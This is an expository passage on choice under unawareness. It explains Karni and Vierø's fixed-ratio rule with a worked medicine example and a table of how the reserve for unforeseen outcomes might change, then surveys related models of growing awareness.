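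Suppose success is worth 10 and failure is worth 0. The established medicine succeeds with probability 0.7, so it is worth 7. The new one succeeds with probability 0.75, fails with probability 0.15 and has an unforeseen result with probability 0.1. If u is the utility of the unforeseen, the new medicine is worth

0.75 × 10 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.1 × u = 7.5 + 0.1u.

The person should take the new medicine if u is above −5. As on the termination reading, the missing 0.1 is a known risk of an outcome whose value someone has to set. That value, u, is low for a person who fears the unknown and high for one who finds it exciting.

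An observer can infer the size of a person's reserve from their choices. If someone is indifferent between a 90% chance of a prize and getting the same prize only if nothing unforeseen happens, their reserve is 10%. An observer can also infer that a reserve exists without measuring it. Someone who would rather bet on the new medicine succeeding than on the old one, but takes the old one anyway, must be considering something besides success and failure.

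If the new medicine turns out to cause a rash, Karni and Vierø's theory fixes the ratio of success to failure at 5 to 1, as before. It doesn't fix the size of the remaining reserve, and all of these responses are consistent with it:

| | Success | Failure | Rash | Still unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.75 | 0.15 | – | 0.10 |
| Sense of ignorance shrinks | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
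| Sense of ignorance stays the same | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Sense of ignorance grows | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Karni and Vierø think each response can be reasonable. As explorers mapped the Earth, fewer regions remained to discover, but the discovery of DNA's structure suggested that biologists had more left to learn than they had realised. In *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, Vierø (2021) extends the theory to decisions over long periods, during which people may expect many such discoveries.

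*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies the fixed-ratio rule to sampling, where it implies that finding a new species shouldn't change the relative probabilities of the species already seen. This fits random sampling well, since catching one new moth gives the biologist no evidence about which of two familiar species is more common. But a discovery can also be evidence about the old possibilities. If a doctor learns that the rash appears only when the medicine is working, success should become more probable relative to failure. *Unforeseen Evidence* handles such cases by combining ordinary conditioning with expanding the list, so the ratios stay fixed only if conditioning doesn't change them.

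The precise probability of 0.1 in Karni and Vierø's theory comes from their axioms, including independence, which people often violate in Ellsberg's urn problem. Other economists don't assume a single precise probability. *A representation result* (Walker and Dietz, 2011) studies people who know they are unaware of something and may be averse to that ignorance. In Asen Kochov's 2010 model, which Karni and Vierø discuss, a person has a set of priors and updates each by Bayes' rule as their picture of the world becomes more detailed. DiGiovanni's essays on altruists also use a set of priors.

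*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) belongs to a branch of this research that studies interactions in which one person may know of a possibility that another has never considered, and can choose whether to mention it. The fixed-ratio rule needs particular care here. A patient who first hears about the rash from a rival manufacturer learns both that the rash is possible and that the rival wanted her to know about it. The rival's motive may change the relative probabilities she assigns to the outcomes she already had in mind.
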